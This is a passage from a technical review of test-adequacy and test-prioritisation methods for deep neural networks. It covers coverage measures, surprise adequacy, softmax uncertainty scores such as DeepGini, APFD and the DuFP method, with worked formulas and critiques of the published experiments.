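- Dong and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared coverage with estimates of how easily small changes to an input alter the network's output. The correlation was weak.
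- Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose work Guo and colleagues also describe, counted violations of metamorphic relations instead of wrong labels. Some coverage measures correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations did not hold up across datasets, relations and sizes of test set.

Ren and colleagues' experiment helps explain why coverage so often appears to respond to failures. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and altered each in two ways, once with harmless noise that left the prediction unchanged and once to make an adversarial example. Adding the adversarial examples to the original texts raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points on models of the same type as Llama-2, while adding the harmless versions raised it by 21.6 points. Averaged over all measures and model types, the adversarial examples added only 0.2 to 0.3 points more than the noise.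 Many of these differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to be useful. A researcher who added only the adversarial examples would have seen a large rise in coverage and might have attributed it to the failures.

### Layer-wise and distribution-aware measures

Defenders of coverage have mostly replied that the early measures were too crude. Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a better one, including that it should use the continuous activations, take account of correlations between neurons, and need no threshold. Their own measure, NLC, treats the activations of a layer as a statistical distribution. For a layer with m neurons, it is

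NLC = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j over the test set. It is large when the two neurons vary a lot and do so together, and for i = j it is simply the variance of one neuron. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

To test NLC, Yuan and colleagues slightly changed 1,000 images without changing the network's answers. They argued that this set should score lower than an ordinary test set of 10,000 images, and only NLC gave it a lower score. Kim and colleagues reply that such images are not necessarily weak tests, because the changes move them closer to the point where the network's answer flips. They made 101 mutants of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the original test images killed 44 of them, while slightly altered images killed 46. This difference does not show that the altered images are better tests, but it casts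 doubt on the assumption that they are worse.

Kim and colleagues' more serious objection is that, under this formula, adding tests can lower coverage. If two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, and therefore lowers coverage. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. The tester keeps all four inputs and gets 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, but discards those two and gets 100 if they come last.

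When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times, the lowest NLC score was between 0.84% and 10.42% below the highest, depending on the network and dataset. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the sum contains little information about the other layers. NLC also has no maximum, so it gives testers no point at which to stop. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations occupy. They acknowledge that the determinant would not solve the basic problems.

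The newer measures had mixed results on language models. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, NLC without the ordering fix fell whenever they added adversarial examples. A measure that estimates which neurons causally influence others rose significantly more for adversarial examples than for noise on all three types of model, though by at most half a percentage point.

### Coverage-guided testing since 2025

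The best recent result for coverage comes from using it to guide a search. Ren and colleagues first generated 10,000 texts through random changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, and 1,589 of them caused failures. They then kept texts that raised neuron, boundary or strong activation coverage and altered them again. Out of 10,000 texts, 2,045 caused failures when the search used all three measures, 29% more than with the random changes, but only 1,604 did when it used neuron coverage alone. The search with all three measures took about 265 seconds for classification and over two hours for tasks such as translation. Some of the gain may come from altering the same text repeatedly, which moves it further from the original. A comparison with a search that keeps texts at random would show how much coverage contributes.

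Guo and colleagues' survey covers 89 papers on coverage-guided testing published between October 2017 and April 2025. It classifies methods and summarises earlier findings but includes no new experiments. Guo and colleagues conclude that structural coverage correlates weakly with robustness and fairness, and that raising it does not necessarily reveal more errors. They also report that choosing inputs for labelling by coverage generally works less well than choosing them by uncertainty. The evidence comes mainly from small image classifiers, with 64 of the studies using MNIST and 50 using versions of LeNet. Some coverage measure may therefore work better on other kinds of network, though the results on language models give little reason to expect this.

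Neuron coverage remains in use despite these findings. The ADEPT framework, which Kao and colleagues presented in October 2026, includes the original measure and the four refinements described above. The paper describes the software and reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that these measures work. ADEPT does make them easier to evaluate, since a researcher can run them and competing measures on the same network and test set.

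## Surprise as distance from the training data

Coverage is a property of a whole test set, so a tester learns little from it about any single input. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed scoring each input by its surprise, which is how much the network's activations on that input differ from its activations on the training data. They expected networks to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so a good test set should contain surprising ones. But an input can also be too surprising to be worth testing, such as a picture of a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs.

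The tester chooses some neurons, usually a whole layer, and records their activations on an input x as a list of numbers called the activation trace α(x). In the four-neuron example above, the trace of input 1 is (0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.6). The tester records the traces of all training inputs once, then compares each new input's trace with them.

For a classifier, it usually makes sense to compare the new input only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. A picture classified as a horse may look ordinary among all the training pictures but unusual among those classified as horses. Because the class is the network's prediction, the tester can compute surprise without a label.

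### Three formulas

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) is high where training traces are sparse:

LSA(x) = −ln f(x), with f(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and K is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that peaks at zero. The method, called kernel density estimation, centers one such curve on each training trace and averages them. Suppose the trace is a single activation, the training data gave activations of 0 and 1, and each curve has a standard deviation of 1. A new activation of 0.5 has a density f of 0.352 and an LSA of 1.04, while one of 3 has a density of 0.029 and an LSA of 3.53.

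Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) applies only to classifiers. The tester first finds the reference point xₐ, which is the training input of the same predicted class whose trace is nearest to that of x. From xₐ, the tester then finds the nearest training trace of any other class, x_b. DSA is the ratio of the two distances:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

Suppose class A has training traces at (0,0) and (1,0), and class B has one at (4,0). The network assigns two new inputs to class A, with traces at (2,0) and (1,2). The reference point for both is (1,0), which is 3 away from class B. The first input is 1 away from the reference point, so its DSA is 1/3. The second is 2 away, so its DSA is 2/3.

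The second input is more surprising because it is twice as far from the nearest example of its own class. The first is closer to class B (2 away, compared with 3.6), but the formula does not use the distance from the input to class B. Dividing by that distance would give 0.50 and 0.55, so the second input would still score higher, but only slightly.

DSA rises with distance from the training data in any direction, including directly away from the boundary between two classes. Kim and colleagues present it as a way to find inputs close to that boundary, but it does not always do so. For example, a third input at (−3,0), also assigned to class A, lies on the far side of A from B. Its reference point is (0,0), so its DSA is 3/4, the highest of the three.

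The third formula comes from *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), a case study of a driving system. It replaces the individual training traces with their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which holds the variances and covariances of the neurons:

MDSA(x) = √((α(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α(x) − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance. If the neurons vary independently, the formula divides each neuron's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose two neurons have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and a new input puts both 0.5 above their means. The deviations are 5 and 0.5 standard deviations, so MDSA is √(25 + 0.25), or about 5.02, and nearly all of it comes from the neuron that usually varies less.

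*Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) omits the inverse sign on C from this formula. This must be a slip, because the paper lists inverting the matrix among the computations the method requires.

MDSA is much faster than LSA and DSA, which compare each new input with the training traces one by one. On a network that reads house numbers, Kim and colleagues needed about 1,805 seconds for DSA, 325 for LSA and 16 for MDSA. Weiss and Tonella calculate that a fast parallel version of DSA could need over 98 gigabytes of memory for MNIST's 60,000 small training images, with 1,600 neurons per trace.

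### Surprise coverage

To judge a whole test set, the tester divides the range of surprise from 0 to an upper bound U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one input:

SC = (buckets with at least one input) / n

If the DSA range from 0 to an upper bound of 2 is divided into four buckets, each 0.5 wide, inputs with DSA of 1/3 and 2/3 fall into the first and second buckets, so coverage is 50%. Another input with a DSA of 0.4 doesn't increase coverage, because the first bucket is already covered, and neither does one with a DSA of 2.5, because it lies above the bound.

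The upper bound excludes irrelevant inputs, but no theory determines where it should lie. Kim and colleagues set it by hand. For LSA, they used 2,000 for a network that classifies handwritten digits, 100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 5 for a driving network. In 2023 they added a lower bound, because LSA is negative wherever the density exceeds one. A coverage of 60% therefore means little unless the tester reports the layer, the bounds and the number of buckets. Each input can cover at most one bucket, so a test set needs at least 1,000 inputs to fill the 1,000 buckets used in these experiments.

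The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 29.5% of the LSA buckets and 46.0% of the DSA buckets. Adding 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five methods raised these figures to 62.0% and 72.3%. Kim and colleagues took this as evidence that surprise coverage responds to more varied inputs. They did not add harmlessly altered images, and Ren and colleagues' experiments on other coverage measures suggest that such images might have raised coverage nearly as much.

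### Surprise, accuracy and adversarial examples

The simplest of the original experiments ranked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise, and accuracy was lower among the more surprising ones. The 2023 paper found the same pattern on ImageNet, so the link between surprise and mistakes is not limited to small networks.

Kim and colleagues also used surprise to detect adversarial examples. They fitted a simple classifier to the surprise scores of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images and tested it on another 9,000 of each. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial image higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 50% for guessing.

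The best results on MNIST were 100%. On CIFAR-10, DSA's best score was 94.53%, for adversarial examples made with the Carlini-Wagner method and traces from the deepest layer tested. In the same layer, its scores for the other four methods ranged from 70.35% to 90.47%. LSA was even less consistent. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, it scored 99.77% against one method and 51.86%, barely better than guessing, against a variant of that method.

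### What the 77.5% gain compares

The best-known number from the original paper is an accuracy gain of up to 77.5% from retraining. Kim and colleagues drew 100 adversarial examples at random from the lowest quarter of the surprise range, trained the network on them for five more passes, and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial examples of the same type. They repeated this with examples from the lower half, the lower three quarters and the full range up to the bound, with 20 runs each.

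The headline figure of 77.5% comes from an MNIST network that classified 11.65% of the adversarial examples correctly before retraining. Accuracy rose to 15.60% after retraining with examples from the lowest quarter of the range, and to 27.69% with examples from the full range. The figure is the relative difference between these two ways of choosing retraining examples, which is about 12 percentage points in absolute terms. The better network still misclassified more than 72% of the adversarial examples.

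Another problem with treating this as evidence for guidance by surprise is that drawing at random from the full range is almost the same as drawing at random from all the adversarial examples, since it leaves out only those above the upper bound. The result suggests that testers should not retrain on unsurprising examples alone, but it does not show that selecting by surprise is better than selecting at random.

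The gain also shrank when the team repeated the experiment for the 2023 paper. The same comparison on a similar network gave 24.57% and 28.86%, a relative gain of 17%. Across all networks, attacks and formulas, the full range was best in 39 of 66 comparisons, but the differences were mostly small and showed no consistent pattern. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, retraining lowered accuracy against one type of adversarial example from 44% to around 40%, whichever range the retraining examples came from. Kim and colleagues now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining.

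### Layers, random training and speed

A tester who uses surprise must choose a layer, and this choice can matter more than the formula. Against Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST, LSA scored 99.61% in one layer and 37.96% in the last hidden layer. Kim and colleagues found that the deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 cases, although many researchers had assumed it would be best because it represents the most abstract features. The best layer varied with the type of adversarial example, so a tester can find it only by trying the score on the kind of failure it is meant to detect.

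The results also depend on chance events in training. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained 100 MNIST networks with the same design and measured how well surprise separated ordinary images from altered ones. They used adversarial examples and also more realistic corruptions, such as changes in contrast. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the averages were:

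| | Adversarial | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| LSA | 0.92 | 0.78 |

This confirms the original finding that surprise can detect unusual inputs, though it works less well on the realistic corruptions. For adversarial examples, LSA ranged from 0.882 on the worst network to 0.963 on the best, while DSA varied by only 0.023. Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks. That is sensible for research but awkward for a team testing the one network it plans to release. All 100 networks used MNIST, so the difference between LSA and DSA may not hold on other datasets.

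The same paper made surprise much faster to compute. A rewritten program cut the time for DSA on 10,000 test images from 132 seconds to 4 on one computer, without changing the method. The paper also tested using only part of the training data, chosen by random sampling or by leaving out either the most surprising inputs or near-duplicates. Random sampling worked about as well as the two more elaborate strategies. With a third of the training data, DSA lost less than 1% of its ability to detect adversarial examples, and LSA still worked well with half.

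Kim and colleagues used as little as 10% of the training data and found that the ranking of inputs stayed similar on most networks. On ImageNet, this reduced the time for MDSA from over four hours to 26 minutes, but the rank correlation with the full calculation fell to 0.75. Running the network on 1.2 million training images to collect the traces took most of the four hours, so a faster formula would not have helped much.

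*Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that a team at the camera maker Axis Communications compared surprise with other measures and chose a different one, partly because calculating surprise did not scale to its data. Researchers often use surprise as a baseline for other methods. Weiss and colleagues found 15 papers that used it in experiments. Seven used it as a baseline, and the method under study outperformed it. The other eight used it to check existing methods or as part of a new one. *MetaSel* (2025), which proposes a way to choose test inputs for fine-tuned networks, still includes all three formulas among its baselines.

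### Saving labels for a driving system

The most practical test of surprise is the 2020 driving study, carried out with the carmaker Hyundai. The study tested a segmentation network, which outlines and identifies each object in a road image. Labelling such images is slow because a person has to trace the outlines by hand.

*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* found that the network's segmentations were worse on more surprising images. Engineers can use this relationship to estimate how well the network does on images that nobody has labelled. According to the study, this saves 30% to 50% of the labelling work, depending on how much evaluation error the engineers accept. Choosing images for retraining by surprise gave mixed results compared with choosing them at random.

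The saving is large enough to matter to a company, and the paper states the trade-off openly. But engineers may stop looking at images with low surprise. If the network makes a systematic mistake on a common kind of scene, the estimate will not reveal it. Labelling a small random sample of the low-surprise images would be a cheap way to check for such mistakes.

### Text

Kim and Yoo (2021), in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, applied surprise to networks for three language tasks. Surprise worked well for the networks that sorted news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment, whose accuracy fell steadily as surprise rose. It did not work well for a five-way sentiment classifier that was right only about 45% of the time. Kim and Yoo suspect that this network was badly trained, in which case its training traces are a poor basis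 for comparison.

The second task was to label each name in a sentence as a person, place, organisation or something else. LSA and MDSA sometimes failed to separate easy names from hard ones, probably because the traces for one label form several separate groups. Suppose half of a label's training traces have an activation of 0 and the other half an activation of 10. The mean and the standard deviation are both 5. MDSA then assigns a surprise of 0 to a new activation of 5, which is far from every training trace, and a higher surprise of 1 to an activation of 10, which half of the training traces have.

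Kim and Yoo therefore sort the training traces into clusters and measure the distance only to the nearest one. They also modified LSA to describe the traces as a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions. These changes often helped with names, but they were not enough for the third task, finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. One of the question-answering networks sometimes did better on inputs with high LSA than on inputs with low LSA.

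All these networks are much older and smaller than current language models, and they gave short, fixed kinds of output. A chatbot produces many traces while writing a long reply, so a tester would first have to decide which ones to compare.

A tester may have the network but not its training data. *DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) generates substitute images with a diffusion model, a network that produces new images resembling those it has learned from. Surprise computed from the substitutes had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ordinary surprise on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on ImageNet. This would let testers use surprise without the training data, but the substitute scores share any weaknesses of ordinary surprise scores.

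### Novelty, difficulty and irrelevance

Surprise measures how unusual an input's activations are in the chosen layer. It is a somewhat loose measure of novelty, because its formulas can rank the same inputs differently. Kim and colleagues found that the correlation between the LSA and DSA rankings was 0.86 on the house-number network but only 0.10 on the CIFAR-10 network. No independent standard of surprise exists to show which ranking is right.

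Novel inputs are often difficult, as the accuracy experiments show, but not always. Some of the altered road images in the 2023 paper had high surprise even though they were hardly distorted and merely had a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data. A good driving network might handle such images well. In Weiss and Tonella's comparison, simple scores computed from the softmax outputs ranked inputs by difficulty better than surprise did, and with much less computation.

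Surprise cannot separate useful novelty from irrelevance either. The road images with the highest scores tended to be the ones that people found hardest to recognise. A rare but realistic accident scene and a smear of random pixels could get the same score, so an upper bound on surprise would keep or discard both, although a tester would want only the accident scene. Testers therefore have to inspect the most surprising inputs or use a separate check that they are realistic.

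The more serious weakness is that an input can have low surprise even when the network gets it wrong, because the network may have learned the wrong answer for similar training inputs. In the earlier example, the labelling firm marked all the lorries in the training set as cars. A new lorry will produce a trace close to those of the training lorries, so the network will call it a car and its surprise will be low. If its trace exactly matches that of a training lorry, its DSA is 0.

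Adversarial examples can be familiar in the same sense. The score of 37.96% for Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST was below 50% because many of them were less surprising than real test images, as measured by LSA in the last hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that the relationship between surprise, adversarial examples and natural errors needed more study.

Kim and colleagues argue that high surprise is necessary, though not sufficient, for an input to be useful in retraining, because high surprise suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. The mislabelled lorries are a counterexample, since retraining that network requires correctly labelled lorries, all of which would have low surprise. A team that labels only surprising inputs would never find this fault, so it should spend part of its labelling budget on inputs chosen at random.

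## Uncertainty as a way to rank inputs

Most uncertainty scores need only the network's output, while computing surprise requires the training data and access to the network's hidden layers. If a classifier gives "cat" an output of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, a slightly different picture could have reversed the answer, so a mistake seems more likely than if the output for "cat" were 0.99. A team with 10,000 unlabelled photographs and money for 500 labels can sort the photographs by uncertainty and label the 500 with the highest scores.

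### Four scores from the softmax output

Let p₁ to p_N be the softmax outputs for one input, and let a be the largest of them and b the second largest. Four scores are common:

- DeepGini is 1 − (p₁² + … + p_N²).
- The top-value score is 1 − a.
- The margin score is 1 − (a − b).
- Entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_N ln p_N), where an output of zero contributes nothing.

Feng and colleagues, who proposed DeepGini, explain it with a bag of shapes. If 90% of the shapes are triangles and 10% are circles, two shapes drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and differ with probability 0.18. If the bag has equal numbers of each, they differ with probability 0.5. DeepGini applies the same calculation to classes instead of shapes.

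DeepGini is highest when all classes have the same output, and only then. This follows from the identity

Σ(pᵢ − 1/N)² = Σpᵢ² − 1/N

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only if every pᵢ equals 1/N. DeepGini therefore cannot exceed 1 − 1/N. Feng and colleagues present this single maximum as an attraction of their score, but entropy and the top-value score have it too. The margin score does not, because it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two classes tie for first place. The scores can therefore disagree about which of two inputs is more uncertain:

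| Softmax output | DeepGini | Top-value | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.09 |

Only the margin score puts (0.5, 0.5, 0) first. DeepGini and the top-value score can also disagree. An input with output (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) scores 0.595 on DeepGini and 0.45 on the top-value score. An input with output (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.5 on both, so only DeepGini ranks the first input higher.

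If the softmax outputs were accurate probabilities, the chance of a wrong answer would be exactly 1 − a, where a is the largest output, so no other score could rank inputs better on average than the top-value score. DeepGini can do better only where the outputs are inaccurate, and nothing in its derivation suggests that it corrects for that inaccuracy.

### Why the scores agree when there are two classes

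With two classes, the outputs are a and 1 − a, where a lies between 0.5 and 1. The scores become:

- top-value: 1 − a
- margin: 1 − (a − (1 − a)) = 2(1 − a)
- DeepGini: 1 − a² − (1 − a)² = 2a(1 − a)
- entropy: −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

The top-value and margin scores fall as a rises. DeepGini and entropy do too, because their slopes, 2 − 4a and ln((1 − a)/a), are negative for every a above 0.5. For example, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers DeepGini from 0.48 to 0.18 and entropy from 0.67 to 0.33. All four scores therefore put any set of inputs in the same order, from the smallest a to the largest.

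This is why the four scores got identical results, to two decimal places, when Weiss and Tonella compared them on a network that sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. A comparison on a two-class task cannot show which score is best.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but a tester can leave it on and run the network many times on the same input. Each run switches off different neurons, and disagreement between the runs is a sign of uncertainty. Weiss and Tonella ran each input 200 times and used the variation ratio, the share of runs that do not give the most common answer. If 150 runs give "cat" and 50 give "dog", the ratio is 0.25.

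This method has a better theoretical basis than a single softmax output because it partly accounts for uncertainty about the weights. But it is much slower and requires a network with dropout layers.

### Scoring an order

The usual measure of an ordering is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. Despite the name, researchers in this field count failures. For n inputs, of which k fail at ranks o₁ to o_k,

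APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

Suppose there are ten inputs and the failures are at ranks 1 and 4. APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. The term 5/20 is the average rank of the failures, 2.5, divided by the number of inputs. A random order gives an APFD of 0.5 on average.

The best possible APFD is 1 − k/(2n), so it depends on the share of inputs that fail. In the example it is 0.90, with the failures at ranks 1 and 2. If half of all inputs fail, a perfect order scores 0.75. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that the best order scores 1 and the worst 0, which turns the 0.80 in the example into 0.875. Rescaled and unscaled scores are not directly comparable, and neither are unscaled scores for networks with very different accuracies.

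APFD also depends little on where the last few failures are ranked. If 100 of 10,000 inputs fail, an order that puts 99 of the failures first and the other one last still has an APFD of 98.5%.

### DeepGini's original results

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on four image collections, with two networks for each. They compared it with orders based on neuron coverage and surprise coverage. Such an order can come from sorting the inputs by the coverage each achieves alone or from repeatedly picking the input that adds the most new coverage.

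DeepGini ranked the MNIST test images in 0.45 seconds, and its order had a rescaled APFD of 0.984. The best coverage-based order scored 0.658. One version of k-multisection coverage took over nine hours to produce an order that scored 0.599. When Feng and colleagues added adversarial examples to the test set, DeepGini's score rose to 0.991, while none of the coverage-based orders scored much above 0.5.

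The comparison's score of 0.023 for top-k coverage looks wrong. Coverage reaches its maximum after about 1% of the inputs, and the method should then order the rest at random, which should give a score of about 0.5. Weiss and Tonella got 49.75% for a similar order. The low score probably comes from the way the original program handled ties. DeepGini's advantage does not depend on it.

### The 2022 replication

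Weiss and Tonella compared DeepGini with 38 other methods: 24 based on neuron coverage, ten on surprise and four on uncertainty. They wrote their own code without consulting the original. Their four case studies were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and the IMDB reviews. Each had an ordinary test set and a second one that also contained corrupted inputs, such as blurred pictures or reviews with typing errors. Because training is partly random, they trained 100 networks for each case study. The total was 32,200 networks, including those retrained on selected inputs.

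Some of the average APFD scores were:

| | MNIST | MNIST with corrupted images | CIFAR-10 | IMDB | Time for MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.22% | 87.80% | 70.89% | 73.52% | 1 s |
| Top-value | 98.22% | 88.09% | 70.81% | 73.52% | 1 s |
| Margin | 98.21% | 88.61% | 70.55% | 73.52% | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.20% | 87.27% | 70.97% | 73.52% | 1 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.35% | 90.59% | – | 60.38% | 221 s |
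| DSA | 92.48% | 69.73% | 61.17% | 66.20% | 1,060 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 51.30% | 70.36% | 50.31% | 51.32% | 37 s |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 38.64% | 44.97% | 48.58% | 26.53% | 11 s |

The replication confirmed that DeepGini is faster than coverage and surprise and finds failures earlier. However, Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference between DeepGini and two other softmax scores, entropy and the top-value score. The top-value score is one minus the highest softmax value, which the network already computes. They recommend comparing any new method with this score.

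Neuron coverage scored low on the reviews because the model failed more often on those with low coverage, the opposite of what supporters of coverage expected. Reversing an order turns an APFD of x into 1 − x, so labelling the reviews with the lowest coverage first would have scored 73.47%, practically the same as DeepGini. A tester without labels would not have known to reverse the order, and on CIFAR-10 reversing it would have given only 51.42%.

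### Why adversarial examples favoured DeepGini

On MNIST, DeepGini scored over 98% in the original experiment with adversarial examples, but 87.80% in the replication with corrupted images. Only the original score is rescaled, but this explains at most about three points of the roughly ten-point gap, because only about 6% of the inputs in the corrupted test set fail.

Weiss and Tonella attribute the difference to how adversarial examples are made. Many attacks look for the smallest change to an image that gives a wrong answer, so they stop when the output for a wrong class just overtakes the output for the right one. The output may then be something like (0.51, 0.48, 0.01), which every softmax score ranks near the top. Coverage and surprise use the hidden layers, so they do not benefit in the same way. Corrupted images are a fairer test because they are made without using the network's outputs.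 This explanation fits an earlier result in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), where uncertainty scores correlated with misclassification at about 0.4 on real data and 0.6 when the data included adversarial examples.

However, the advantage depends on the attack. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the softmax scores on mixtures of ordinary images and adversarial images made with five attacks. On three of the four image collections, DeepGini scored between 49.6% and 51.6%, about the same as a random order. The scores probably failed because some of these attacks, such as projected gradient descent, normally run for a fixed number of steps even after the answer has changed, which can leave the network with a high output for the wrong class. On the fourth collection, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, DeepGini reached 84.3%.

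### Confident errors

The main objection to uncertainty scores is that networks can be confidently wrong. An output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a DeepGini score of 0.04 and a top-value score of 0.02, so it goes to the bottom of the list whether or not the answer is right. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong class may get a high output, but reply that DeepGini still finds many failures early. This is a good reply for a team that wants to find as many failures as possible on a fixed budget, but it is less reassuring if the team needs to find the most dangerous ones, because a system that passes uncertain cases to a person will act on confident errors without anyone checking them.

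*Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification Based Misbehavior Predictors* distinguishes "certain but incorrect" cases from "uncertain but correct" ones. The uncertain but correct cases are less serious because they only waste labeling effort, whereas certain but incorrect cases may never be reviewed.

Calibration is a possible remedy. It adjusts the outputs so that answers with an output of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. The simplest method divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. This can make the outputs much more accurate as probabilities, but with two classes it doesn't change the order of the inputs, because a larger gap between the raw scores still gives a larger top output. With more classes it can change the order, but a confident error will usually stay near the bottom of the ranking.

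A method must bring in other information to change the order substantially. Li and colleagues tested two methods that do, NNS and FAST, which they also class as calibration. NNS smooths an input's outputs using those of similar inputs, and FAST leaves out some of the network's internal features. Neither consistently improved on plain DeepGini. NNS beat it on seven of 18 test sets, and FAST did so on four. NNS helped most on the adversarial images where the softmax scores had failed, raising APFD on Fashion-MNIST from 51.6% to 58.3%, but it lowered APFD on the ordinary Fashion-MNIST images from 83.7% to 80.6%.

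Another approach is to select inputs that are diverse as well as uncertain. The most uncertain inputs may all be alike, for instance a hundred scrawled digits that could be 4 or 9, and *SETS A Simple yet Effective DNN Test Selection Approach* (2026) warns that the resulting failures may share one fault. *DeepGD* describes an earlier remedy, adaptive test selection, which adds inputs to the test set one at a time, preferring uncertain ones whose softmax outputs follow a different pattern from those of the inputs already chosen.

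In Li and colleagues' comparison, adaptive test selection had an APFD of 69.3% on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images, well below DeepGini's 83.7%. But APFD is the wrong measure of diversity, because it counts a hundred similar failures the same as a hundred different ones. The more basic limitation is that choosing varied inputs from among the uncertain ones misses errors the model makes with high confidence. A method has to give some weight to inputs with low uncertainty to find those errors.

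### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

In September 2026, Li and colleagues proposed DuFP, which tries to catch confident errors by looking at the training data around an input. An answer can be doubtful because another class is almost as plausible (ambiguity) or because the input is unlike other members of its predicted class (atypicality). Softmax scores may miss the latter. DuFP works in five steps:

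1. It records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training input, scales each list of activations to length 1, and sorts the lists by their correct class.
2. For a new input and each class c, it measures the distance r_c to the k-th nearest training input of that class, where k is a fixed share of the size of the class. A short distance means that the class is dense around the input. The estimated density is proportional to 1/r_c^d, where d is the number of neurons in the layer.
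3. It multiplies each density by the class's share of the training data to estimate how probable the class is. Ambiguity is the probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class.
4. Atypicality is one divided by the density of the predicted class.
5. It takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

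Suppose there are two equally large classes and only two neurons. One input lies 0.1 from its predicted class and 0.2 from the rival, and another lies 0.4 and 0.8 away. Both have the same ambiguity, (0.1/0.2)² = (0.4/0.8)² = 0.25. Atypicality is 16 times as high for the distant input, so DuFP ranks it above the nearer one. DuFP resembles distance-based surprise, but its ambiguity score uses the distance from the input itself to the rival class, which DSA does not use.

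Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial versions of four image collections and two text collections. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second highest in the other four. Its average lead over DeepGini was 2.4 percentage points on ordinary data, 1.5 on corrupted data and 6.7 on adversarial data. The largest leads, over 15 points each, were on adversarial images of clothes and house numbers. DuFP took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes on the largest text collection, while DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second on each. Labeling thousands of inputs by hand takes far longer than 19 minutes.

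The comparison with surprise is weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues converted the surprise scores into surprise coverage and picked inputs that filled new buckets, rather than sorting the inputs by score. With this method, DSA scored close to 50% wherever they could run it. Weiss and Tonella had found that sorting by the raw scores works much better, with 92.48% for DSA on MNIST against roughly 65% for the coverage version. Since DuFP and DSA use the same kind of information, sorting by raw DSA would have been the most informative comparison.

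The study also supports the replication's conclusion about simple baselines. The four softmax scores had average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7. Six recent methods had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7, and several of them took over ten minutes on small image collections. DuFP's average rank was 1.2.

DuFP cannot find every kind of confident error. It would also miss the mislabelled lorries that surprise misses, because they lie in a dense region of "cars", far from any other class.

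### Choosing inputs for retraining

Testers also use uncertainty scores to choose inputs for retraining, which machine learning researchers call active learning. People label the chosen inputs, and developers add them to the training set and retrain the network. The aim is to improve the network's performance on other inputs rather than to find failures. An unreadable digit, for example, may cause a failure, but training on it may not help the network classify other digits.

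Feng and colleagues split a set of adversarial examples in half. For each ranking method, they added the top-ranked 10% of one half to the training data and measured accuracy on the other half. Average accuracy rose from zero to 96% with DeepGini and to between 83% and 85% with the coverage-based orders. They did not compare these results with random selection, and even the coverage-based orders produced large gains.

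Weiss and Tonella included random selection as a baseline and used more realistic data. On corrupted MNIST images, accuracy was 93.68% before retraining and 95.52% after retraining on randomly selected inputs. Retraining on inputs selected by DeepGini gave accuracy 0.89 points higher than random selection did. On the other three corrupted sets, DeepGini's gain over random selection ranged from 0.37 to 1.30 points, and on ordinary data it never exceeded 0.17 points. Some coverage methods did worse than random selection.

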